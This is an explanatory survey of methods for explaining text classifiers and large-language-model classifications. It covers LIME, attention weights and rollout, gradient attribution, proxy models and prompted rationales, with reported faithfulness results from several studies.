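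| Method | Task 1, reviews | Task 1, abstracts | Task 2, reviews | Task 2, abstracts | Task 3, reviews | Task 3, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
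| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

LIME was clearly the best at showing what the classifier had predicted, but it was no better than random words at revealing which review classifier was worse, and no other method was significantly better than random words. Workers did much better in the newsgroup experiment, where the worse classifier relied on obviously irrelevant words like "Posting". The worse review classifier had not been trained for long enough, and its top words may not have looked strange. Participants also tended to prefer whichever explanation had more highlighted text.

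On the second task, LIME scored 0.64 on misclassified texts in both datasets, not far below its 0.74 and 0.75 on correctly classified ones. This counts in LIME's favour, because a faithful method should show the words behind a mistake. But it also means that a user who takes convincing words as a sign that the prediction is correct will often be misled.

On the third task, LIME found good evidence on both sides, which may have left people undecided. Phrases from relevance propagation worked better, especially for abstracts. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think LIME's single words were also harder to use without their context. In one review, a customer complained that a kitchen tool's handles "didn't fit comfortably", and LIME listed "comfortably" as evidence for a positive rating. A participant who saw only that word couldn't tell that it came from a complaint.

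## Explaining classifications by large language models

A large language model can label a review without any training on that task. The user puts the review into a prompt, such as "Is this customer review positive or negative? Service not good. Label:", and the model writes the answer. The model is a transformer trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so the label depends on the probabilities it gives to "positive" and "negative" as the next token. To find out which words produced the label, the user can still look at attention weights, run LIME or ask for a rationale, but none of these methods works quite as it did for the classifiers of 2016.

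### Attention across layers and heads

A transformer computes attention in every layer, and each layer has several heads, which compute separate weights in parallel. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the position that produces the label has 1,024 weights for the word "good". A heat map needs a single number for each word, and there is no obvious way to choose it.

From the second layer on, the attention weights apply to hidden states that contain information from other words. In most large language models, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so the hidden state for "good" can include information from "not", but the one for "service" cannot include information from "good". The word "Label" comes after the review, so its hidden state can collect the review's sentiment in the early layers. If the later layers then attend to "Label", their weights on the review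 may be tiny.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, almost 80 per cent of the attention goes to a marker that opens the text rather than to meaningful words. They argue that this keeps information from different words from mixing too much. When they changed one word of a text given to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", the hidden states of the other words changed much more if the marker was missing. In one attention head they examined closely, the vector it takes from the marker is very short, so a large weight on the marker adds almost nothing to the hidden state.

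Leaving the marker out of the heat map does not solve the problem. If a head puts 0.98 of its attention on the marker and 0.02 on "service", rescaling the remaining weights would give "service" a weight of 1, although the head contributes almost nothing.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to combine the attention weights of all layers into one score per word. One of them, attention rollout, first averages the heads in each layer. It then averages these weights with a weight of 1 on the position itself, because each layer adds its output to what the position already contained. To score a word, it multiplies the weights along each path from the answer back to that word and adds up the products.

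Suppose that a model has two layers and that these are the combined weights:

| Layer and position | Weight on "not" | Weight on "good" | Weight on the answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "good" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Layer 1, answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, answer | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The last layer gives "not" zero weight, but information from "not" can reach the answer through the other two positions. The rollout score is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18 for "not" and 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34 for "good". The other method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe, so a path can carry only as much as its narrowest part. The flow scores are 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for "not" and 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for "good".

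In Abnar and Zuidema's experiments, both methods matched gradients and the effect of removing words more closely than raw attention did. But both use only the attention weights, which have no sign and leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. The opening marker is also a problem for rollout. If every position puts 0.8 of its attention on the marker, the combined weight on it is 0.4 in each layer. The marker can attend only to itself, so after ten layers it has more than 99 per cent of the total score (1 − 0.6¹⁰).

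### Recent tests of attention in language models

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared last-layer attention with other ways of scoring words on Llama and Mistral models of seven to eight billion parameters. The paper's method, Grad-ELLM, multiplies a form of attention by the vector that the attention head takes from each word and by the gradient of the label's score. It then sets negative results to zero, so it cannot show which words count against the label.

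Huang and Chan first had to correct the test. The softer versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness blank out each word at random, with a probability that depends on its score, so a method with higher scores on average retains more of the text. On IMDb reviews, random scores retained 80 words on average and attention only 17, so random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency and attention got 0.052. Huang and Chan therefore raise all of a method's scores to a power that makes their average equal a chosen value. To retain half of "service not good" on average, the scores 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 become about 0.26, 0.45 and 0.80.

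The table combines the results for average retention between 5 and 95 per cent. Higher is better for both measures, and the two figures in a cell are for the two models:

| Reviews and measure | Random | Last-layer attention | Gradient × input | Grad-ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sufficiency | 0.551, 0.401 | 0.603, 0.495 | 0.570, 0.484 | 0.590, 0.481 |
| SST, sufficiency | 0.549, 0.317 | 0.592, 0.453 | 0.588, 0.439 | 0.586, 0.414 |
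| IMDb, comprehensiveness | 0.412, 0.420 | 0.433, 0.463 | 0.402, 0.496 | 0.437, 0.436 |
| SST, comprehensiveness | 0.312, 0.466 | 0.296, 0.336 | 0.303, 0.384 | 0.315, 0.431 |

Surprisingly, attention beats the other two methods in the table on sufficiency for both kinds of review. On comprehensiveness for SST, it does worse than random scores in both models. In one of the models, random scores beat all eight methods that Huang and Chan tested. They also found that most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remains, and they could not tell whether this is because the models need the context or because the methods rank the top words badly.

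Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness over five datasets with both models. With one model, however, its lead depends on a single question-answering dataset, where scores reach 2.4. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and plain attention averages 0.57.

Attention can easily seem to explain an output. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word, for example to name the capital of France without writing "Paris". The model used the forbidden word in 624 cases. It attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 per cent of these failures, but also in 93 per cent of the successes, so the pattern alone does not explain the failures. Rana checked the successes for this pattern only in a revised version of the paper.

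The amount of attention was also nearly the same in failures and successes. Among questions where the forbidden word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction, that word received an average attention weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. Yet the instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability by 0.19 in failures and by 0.90 in successes.

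Failures and successes differed in how much the last layers added to the forbidden word's score. In the final layer, the feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, added 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The attention weights were almost identical in both cases, and most of the difference came from the feed-forward network, which those weights do not describe. Rana averaged the weights over heads, so a few heads may still behave differently in failures. The experiment covers one model and no reviews, but a heat map that highlights "not" in a review has the same weakness unless someone checks whether "not" gets as much attention when the model ignores it.

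### What LIME costs with a language model

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a language model that a company offers through an online interface, but the number of queries is an obstacle. By default, LIME queries the model with 5,000 perturbed texts. It deletes about half of the words on average, so explaining the label of a 150-word review takes about 375,000 words of input. Each query must also repeat the instructions, and a 20-word instruction adds another 100,000 words.

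Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, give a price of $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-4o. At that price, an explanation that requires 750,000 words of input, or roughly a million tokens, costs about $2.50. This is affordable for one disputed review but not for routine use, because each explanation costs thousands of times as much as the label. Liu and colleagues estimate that explaining 50 examples with only 1,000 queries each costs more than $100.

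Longer documents require more queries, and each query is longer. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025), which used reports of up to 3,000 tokens, explanations based on 5,000 perturbed texts varied from run to run, and stable results required about 50,000. That classifier was not a large language model and needed only a few minutes per report, but sending 50,000 perturbed versions of a 3,000-token report to GPT-4o would take up to 150 million tokens, at a cost of $375.

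When an interface returns only the label, LIME also misses effects too small to change that label. If deleting "not" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.99 to 0.60, the label stays the same and LIME records no change. It can still learn from texts where the label flips.

One way to save money is to explain a cheaper model instead. Liu and colleagues run LIME on a small proxy model, after two checks:

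1. For each task, they compare explanations from both models on up to 50 texts. The proxy passes if a statistical test shows that its explanations predict the expensive model's outputs at least 90 per cent as well as the expensive model's own explanations do.
2. For each new text, both models must give the same label. If they disagree, LIME runs on the expensive model after all.

For GPT-4o on SST sentences, this cut the cost by a factor of about 9 on average and 10 with the best proxy, or 14 if the proxy ran on the user's own computer. Nearly all proxies that passed the first check met the 90 per cent standard.

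The standard is fairly weak, because it measures how often LIME's linear model gives the right output for perturbed texts. If most perturbed copies of a negative review remain negative, a linear model can do well without identifying the right words. When one language model is used as a proxy for another, the two can also give the same label for different reasons, and the explanation then describes the proxy rather than the model it stands in for.

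A more practical test gives better support for the proxy's explanations. Liu and colleagues added misleading examples to a prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy on SST fell below 80 per cent, then used explanations to find and remove them. Accuracy rose to 94.0 per cent with the proxy's explanations and 94.2 with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1 after random deletions. The proxy's explanations therefore identified most of the examples that were harming GPT-4o, although whole examples are easier to find than single words.

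### Scoring sentences and phrases before words

The other way to save queries is to score fewer units. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) first scores whole sentences, then divides up to three of the highest-scoring into phrases or words. The number of queries is proportional to the number of units. Suppose a 150-word review has ten 15-word sentences and each unit needs ten queries. Scoring the sentences takes 100 queries. Dividing three of them into words leaves 52 units, made up of 45 words and seven whole sentences, and scoring these takes another 520 queries. The total is 620, compared with 1,500 for scoring every word at the same rate and 5,000 for LIME's default.

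Its version of LIME also limits how many units can be missing at once, so the perturbed texts stay closer to the original. However, a word in a low-scoring sentence never gets its own score. A sentence could score low because "good" and "not" have opposing effects, and the user would then see neither word.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also applies LIME to whole sentences, on the grounds that deleting tokens breaks the grammar and adds noise. This suits a long review, but for "service not good" it would only show that the whole sentence matters. Mihaila and colleagues point out that methods that remove phrases usually need extra linguistic tools and still produce texts with pieces missing.

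For a 150-word review, Mihaila and colleagues' own method gives the classifier 20 rewritten texts, or about 3,000 words of input instead of 750,000. The result depends on which language model writes the texts. On film review sentences, agreement with annotators was 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 0.578 with GPT-4.1. Safety filters can also interfere. LLiMe failed to explain 86 per cent of the hateful posts, probably because the language model refused to paraphrase them. Mihaila and colleagues tested their method only on BERT classifiers, so its accuracy for labels from a large language model is unknown.

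### Asking the model which words mattered

Asking the model to explain itself takes the least computation, since a single prompt can tell it to label the review and quote the three words that led to its decision. The answer looks like a rationale from Lei and colleagues' model, but that model's predictor receives only the extracted words, whereas a language model has the whole review available when it writes both the label and the list. The list cannot influence a label written before it, and a label written after it can depend on the omitted words as well as the quoted ones.

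A developer could restore part of the guarantee by sending only the quoted words to the model in a new query and using the label it returns. The unquoted words could then affect the label only through the choice of quotes. This would be a select-then-predict model with the same weakness as the trained ones.

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared prompted rationales with attention- and gradient-based ones on three tasks. In e-SNLI the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, in FEVER it checks a claim against evidence, and in MedicalBios it identifies a person's medical occupation from a short biography. They told the models to name as many words as human annotators had marked. They then fine-tuned three open models on each task and repeated the tests.

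These are F1 scores for agreement with the annotators, before and after fine-tuning:

| Model and task | Random words | Prompted | Attention | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, e-SNLI | 26.5 | 40.1, 35.3 | 36.3, 42.1 | 40.5, 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B, FEVER | 33.9 | 26.2, 26.5 | 37.2, 38.6 | 36.4, 39.2 |
| Mistral 7B, MedicalBios | 22.0 | 44.1, 45.0 | 37.4, 38.3 | 40.1, 45.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, e-SNLI | 26.5 | 43.1, 30.0 | 28.7, 28.6 | 44.6, 49.2 |
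| Llama 3 8B, FEVER | 33.9 | 28.8, 32.6 | 33.9, 34.8 | 35.3, 36.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, MedicalBios | 22.0 | 60.0, 59.8 | 26.5, 29.6 | 45.6, 46.7 |

Fine-tuning improved the gradient scores in every row but worsened the prompted rationales for e-SNLI. Llama 3 became much more accurate at e-SNLI, but the words it quoted matched the ones people marked less closely. Labelling and naming the important words are therefore at least partly separate skills. Prompting worked best on the biographies, where most of the important words are obvious, such as "surgical". GPT-4 Turbo, which Fayyaz and colleagues could only prompt, had the highest agreement on each task, at 52.5, 43.2 and 60.8.

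To test faithfulness, they masked the chosen words and counted how often the label changed. Before fine-tuning, this test was useless on two of the tasks. Mistral and Llama 2 changed their label in less than 2 per cent of cases on e-SNLI and FEVER even when every word was masked, because they gave nearly the same answer to everything. The results after fine-tuning are more informative. They are percentages of test texts:

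| Model and task | Random words | Prompted | Attention | Gradient × input | Words marked by people | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, e-SNLI | 27 | 16 | 44 | 41 | 50 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B, FEVER | 5 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Mistral 7B, MedicalBios | 3 | 9 | 12 | 17 | 14 | 85 |
| Llama 2 7B, e-SNLI | 27 | 33 | 31 | 46 | 50 | 57 |
| Llama 2 7B, FEVER | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 19 |
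| Llama 2 7B, MedicalBios | 5 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B, e-SNLI | 28 | 22 | 30 | 46 | 51 | 81 |
| Llama 3 8B, FEVER | 9 | 11 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama 3 8B, MedicalBios | 1 | 16 | 11 | 19 | 22 | 73 |

Gradient × input beat prompting in all nine rows, while attention was worse than prompting in two and tied with it in two. On e-SNLI, masking the words Mistral and Llama 3 named changed the label less often than masking random words. This may be partly because the models sometimes listed too few words, or words that were not in the text, which left less to mask.

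The column for people gives the strongest evidence against prompted rationales. The annotators knew nothing about the model, yet the words they marked affected its label more than the words the model named.

The advantage of gradients is less secure in some cases. On the biographies, the gap for Llama 3 is about three texts. Before fine-tuning, when the model was already 83 per cent accurate on this task, masking its prompted words changed the label in 37 per cent of cases, while masking the words selected by gradient × input changed it in 29 per cent.

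### Tests on newer models

In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested the words that GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B named when prompted to explain their classifications of reviews. They blanked out the words a model had named, asked it to fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, and had it label the new review. With GPT-4o, replacing five words flipped the label in 68 per cent of IMDb reviews, which averaged 213 words. Replacing three words flipped it in 44 per cent of these reviews and 93 per cent of short Amazon reviews.

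The test had no comparison with random words, so these rates may be less impressive than they sound. The model could write anything in the gaps, including a new verdict, and three gaps make up more than a quarter of an 11-word review. The rate therefore depends on how much of the text the model can rewrite as well as on whether it named the right words.

Tan and colleagues also had the model first rewrite the review with as few changes as possible to reverse its label, then look at both versions and name the important words. This raised GPT-4o's rate for five words on IMDb from 68 to 70 per cent, a difference of two reviews out of 100. The rewriting step also did better in most of the other comparisons on longer texts.

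A more direct test is to ask models about words whose influence is already known. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, removed each word in turn from mathematics and general knowledge prompts and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's original response. When the change was large enough, they asked the model whether its response depended on that word. Four models from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 families wrongly denied the influence of 9.1 to 68.0 per cent of these words, depending on the model and the dataset.

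The models' denials were reasonable. In a related test on single steps of the models' reasoning, people looked at 150 influential words that a Qwen model had called irrelevant and agreed in 87 per cent of cases that the word was superfluous. Other language models gave much the same verdicts. This suggests that a model answers by judging which words ought to matter, as any sensible reader would, and has no special knowledge of which words did. Answering this way can make a prompted rationale both plausible and unfaithful. Some of the measured influence may arise because removing a word breaks the grammar of the text. But weakening the most influential "irrelevant" word inside the model raised its accuracy by up to 8.9 percentage points, so at least some of these words were reducing accuracy in the intact prompt.

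*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about explanations written in full sentences. It found that other models could predict a language model's behaviour better after reading its explanations. This held for every model in the study, and for the best ones the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The two results are compatible, because an explanation can help by revealing a general rule, such as "complaints about service count as negative", without identifying the words that decided how a particular review was classified.

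*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether existing tests suit such explanations, partly because a language model can give different labels and reasons when it receives the same prompt twice. If a label changes after someone masks the quoted words, the change may be due to chance. Running the unchanged review several times would show how often the label changes anyway, and only a higher rate of change after masking is evidence that the words influenced the label.
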